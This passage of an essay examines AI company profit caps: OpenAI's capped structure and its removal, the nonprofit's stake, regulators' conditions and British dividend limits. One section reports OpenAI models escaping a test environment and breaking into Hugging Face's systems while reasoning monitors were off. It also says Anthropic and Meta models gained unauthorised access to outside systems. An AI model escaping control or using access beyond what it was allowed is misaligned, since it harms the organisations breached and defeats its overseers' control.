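OpenAI hired successfully under its caps, growing from about 100 employees into the best-known AI company in the world. But its employees' returns were far below their reported cap in late 2023, so its experience is weak evidence of whether a company could hire under a low cap.

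### Famous founders

Weiss argues that a few startups can impose terms that would ruin an ordinary startup. Investors compete to back founders with a record of success, and may accept an odd structure to get in. He compares the early OpenAI to the American basketball team at the 1992 Olympics, which included Michael Jordan and Magic Johnson.

Anthropic had a similar appeal to investors. It raised $124 million in its first large funding round in 2021, when the median for that stage was $11 million. It raised $580 million and $450 million in its next two rounds, when the medians were $23 million and $25 million. It introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust with the last of these rounds, so its investors accepted unusual limits on their control, though not on their profits.

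This kind of bargaining power can fade as a company needs more money. A famous founder looking for $10 million can choose among many investors, but very few investors can supply $10 billion. According to OpenAI (2024), the company thought in 2019 that it would have to raise around $10 billion to build AGI. By May 2025, Altman was writing that it needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually perhaps trillions.

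Founders can most easily impose a profit cap when the company is small and returns are far below the limit. By the time returns might reach the cap, a successful AI company may need so much new capital that investors can demand the cap's removal.

### How OpenAI's caps ended

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion by selling convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. ThePrint reported that the funding depended on OpenAI ending its nonprofit board's control and removing the cap on investors' returns. Axios reported in *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't complete its restructuring within two years. OpenAI expected to lose more than $5 billion that year, so repaying them would have been very difficult.

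The pressure grew in 2025, when the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to invest $40 billion. Half of that money depended on the restructuring and the end of the cap.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would give up control of the business, receive some of those shares and run charitable programmes. OpenAI said that investors wanted to back it but, given the sums involved, would "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

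The Not for Private Gain letter of April 2025 asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Its signatories cared most about keeping the nonprofit in control, but they warned that ending the caps might mean "a massive reallocation of wealth from humanity at large" to shareholders. They wanted OpenAI to explain why safeguards that Altman had recommended to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles a year later.

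The following month, OpenAI agreed after talks with both attorneys general to leave the nonprofit in control, but it still planned to remove the caps. Altman explained in a letter to employees, published by OpenAI (2025), that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but that there were now many strong companies.

Competition weakens the wealth-sharing argument for a cap. If ten companies divide the profits from AGI, each is less likely to earn the immense sums that OpenAI once planned to pass on to the public. But competition doesn't weaken the argument that investors and employees with less to gain will be more careful. A company with many rivals is under more pressure to release products early, so it may have a greater need for investors and employees who are careful.

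Altman also gave practical reasons, saying that a public benefit corporation would be easier to understand and that more capital would help OpenAI buy other companies (Fortune, 2025). Companies often pay for acquisitions with their own shares, and the owners of an uncapped startup would want a higher price if they had to accept capped shares. Caps also complicate a stock-market listing, because investors expect all shares of the same class to be worth the same. Two holders with different caps would value the same 1% of the company differently.

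OpenAI's need for new money doesn't fully explain why it also removed the caps for existing holders. In theory, it could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps that Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had already accepted. But Microsoft could veto major changes to OpenAI's structure and employees could leave, so neither group had to accept worse terms than the new investors.

### What the nonprofit received

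OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its right to everything above the caps and received a 26% stake in the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47%, according to OpenAI.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Under the 2023 agreement, the nonprofit would have received only about 2% of the first $275 billion and 100% of anything beyond that. The table assumes that holders' limits never rose and that OpenAI took on no new investors.

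| Total OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | About $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $300 billion | $31 billion | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better with the new shares only if OpenAI pays out less than about $364 billion. If every limit had risen by 20% a year for ten years, that threshold would be about $2.25 trillion. Investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, between the two thresholds. Whether the public gained or lost could therefore depend on the yearly increase, and its full terms aren't public.

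The nonprofit can also use the shares sooner. Under the caps, it might have waited many years for other holders to reach their limits. Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He announced that it would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 the nonprofit said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain (2026) put that at less than 1% of the nonprofit's roughly $200 billion in assets.

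The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later, which pays off if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, its value would have to grow from about $500 billion to more than $5 trillion. The warrant is a little like the nonprofit's old right to returns above the cap, since both reward it if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable.

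OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit could receive under the warrant, and it had not published the details of the caps when the restructuring took effect. Not for Private Gain argued in November 2025 that outsiders could not fully judge the exchange without both. The group also worried that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution, which might influence its decisions about releasing models. The nonprofit's old right to returns above the caps gave it the same incentive, with no limit on the amount it could receive.

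### What the attorneys general and the court decided

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Her office reviewed the recapitalization plan for a year and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general reviewed it in parallel.

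Both agreed not to object, on conditions that mostly concern control. The nonprofit must keep its powers over directors and releases, and the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

None of the conditions limits what a holder can earn. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state relied on OpenAI's assurance that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. The attorneys general seem to have treated the right to returns above the caps as an asset that the nonprofit could exchange at a fair price. If the caps also made holders more careful, that price didn't include the benefit of that care to everyone else.

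The rule requiring directors to disregard the shareholders' profit has some of the effect of a cap, but it doesn't change what shareholders and staff want or the pressure they can put on directors.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether a company may abandon a profit cap. He claimed that OpenAI had broken its promises, and asked the court to undo its for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had violated its mission.

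### Britain's dividend limits

The need for investment has led to looser limits on profit outside OpenAI too. In 2005 the United Kingdom introduced the community interest company, a legal form for businesses that serve a community, such as village shops and local transport services. These companies can sell shares, but the law limits the dividends they pay to private investors.

At first, investors could receive a yearly dividend of at most the Bank of England's base rate plus five percentage points on what they had paid the company for their shares. With the base rate at 4.75%, an investor who had paid £10,000 could receive at most £975 a year. When the base rate fell to 0.5% in 2009, the maximum fell to £550, although the investment had become no safer.

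Investors showed little interest, and in 2010 the limit rose to 20%, or £2,000 a year in this example. In 2014 the government abolished the limit on individual shares. It kept a second limit, which caps dividends at 35% of a company's distributable profits.

The surviving limit applies to the company as a whole and keeps most of the profit in the business. It restricts investors without setting a maximum return for any of them, so shareholders always gain something when profits rise. That makes it more acceptable to investors but less like a profit cap. These companies are tiny compared with OpenAI and rarely hope for enormous success, but they also found it hard to attract investors under a tight limit.

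### Did OpenAI behave differently with a cap?

It might seem possible to test the caps by comparing OpenAI's conduct before and after it removed them.

In May 2025 Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen said OpenAI had "consistently led the industry in subordinating safety concerns" since November 2023, far more than Microsoft and Google (Axios, *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*, 2025). If he was right, OpenAI, whose profit caps were in force, behaved worse than two companies without caps. But he was arguing against OpenAI's plans, and Microsoft and Google are old, rich companies with more to lose from a scandal.

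The most serious known incident came after the caps ended. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that there was no need to stop it. Monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

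There is also evidence of caution at OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and had met no resistance. It isn't clear whether these delays came before or after the caps ended. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its training of new models while it improved its safeguards.

None of this is strong evidence about the caps' effect. The models of 2026 could do far more damage than those of 2023, so the same level of care would have led to worse accidents. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and neither company had ever capped its returns. When OpenAI removed its caps in October 2025, it also changed its legal form, narrowed the nonprofit's control and accepted conditions set by the attorneys general. Any of these changes could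 have affected its behaviour.

Comparing companies has the same problem. Lévesque concluded in November 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all favour financial interest, which suggests that a cap like OpenAI's is not enough to make a company put safety first. But of the three, only OpenAI had ever had a cap, and it might have behaved worse without one.

Companies without caps can also differ a great deal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* suggests that differences in governance may help explain how OpenAI and Anthropic respond to controversial government contracts. Neither company had a cap by the time of that dispute.

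### Would less money be a bad thing?

Weiss argues that lost investment harms the public as well as the startup. A company that can't raise money or hire good engineers will develop all its products more slowly, including the useful and harmless ones. He concludes that society may lose more from the delay than it gains from any extra care.

People who fear advanced AI can draw the opposite conclusion from this argument. If a company is building something dangerous, the public may be better off if the company has less money. On this view, a cap could do good by making investors less willing to fund the work, even if it never changed any holder's mind.

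The disagreement is partly about how dangerous the work is. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of benefiting the public by 100 and a 10% chance of harming it by 500. The public gains 40 on average, so it loses out if the project runs out of money. If the harm would be 1,500, the public loses 60 on average and is better off without the project. If a delay gave researchers time to halve the chance of that harm, the public would gain 20 on average, so it should prefer delaying the project to cancelling it.

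OpenAI has recognised that time can be valuable. In its Charter, it expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that rival instead.

But a cap at one company may not slow AI development. If investors move $5 billion from a capped company to an uncapped rival, the industry has as much money as before, and more of it can earn unlimited returns. The public gets more time only if some of the money leaves the field or the rival uses it less effectively.

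A shortage of money can also push a company to sell products sooner. OpenAI (2024) said that by 2020 it had to show investors that its technology could earn revenue before it reached AGI, "so we built our first product". A capped company that struggles to attract investors has more reason to release products early, and it may cut research that brings in no income, including safety research.

Slower funding for AI is a possible benefit of a profit cap, but an unreliable one when a single company adopts it, because investors can choose a rival. A cap on every AI company would slow the field more, but it would need a law, and investors could still go abroad. A government that wanted slower development could instead restrict the dangerous work directly, without making it harder to finance a harmless medical tool.

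### Who could lock a cap?

OpenAI's caps lasted six years and ended as they were starting to matter. A company that wants its cap to last longer has to give someone who has a reason to keep the cap the power to block its removal.

A promise in a company's charter is weak protection if the owners can change the charter. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and quietly gave up that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). It was still describing itself as one in court a year later. Anthropic's trust is harder to remove, but Weiss points out that a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. If shareholders had the same power over a cap, the people whose returns it limited could vote to abolish it.

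The nonprofit that receives the excess has a better reason to defend the cap, since it would lose that money without it. But OpenAI's nonprofit agreed to the exchange. It may have thought the terms were good, and it also needed the company to survive. After the restructuring, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. A separate charity with no role in running the company could be less willing to give up the cap, though it might also sell its rights for a high enough offer.

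A company could give its cap stronger protection, similar to what the attorneys general secured for OpenAI's mission. OpenAI's business can't change its mission without the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit has to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting. Neither OpenAI nor California can end their agreement unilaterally. Because returns above the cap would belong to a charity, a public official would have the authority to sue over them. But attorneys general have many other duties, and both of them allowed OpenAI to remove its caps.

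A profit cap is hardest to remove when it is set by law. A British community interest company can't turn itself into an ordinary company, even if its shareholders want to. Only the government can relax the limit on its dividends, and it has done so twice.

Founders may also set a permanent cap too low. A company that then needs more money can't correct the mistake, and may have to close or let a larger company hire its staff. One compromise would be to let the company offer new investors a higher cap, or none, while forbidding any change to stakes it has already issued. It could then raise money without handing a windfall to people who had accepted the old terms. Existing investors would have little choice but to keep their capped stakes, while employees could still leave for a company that offers uncapped ones.
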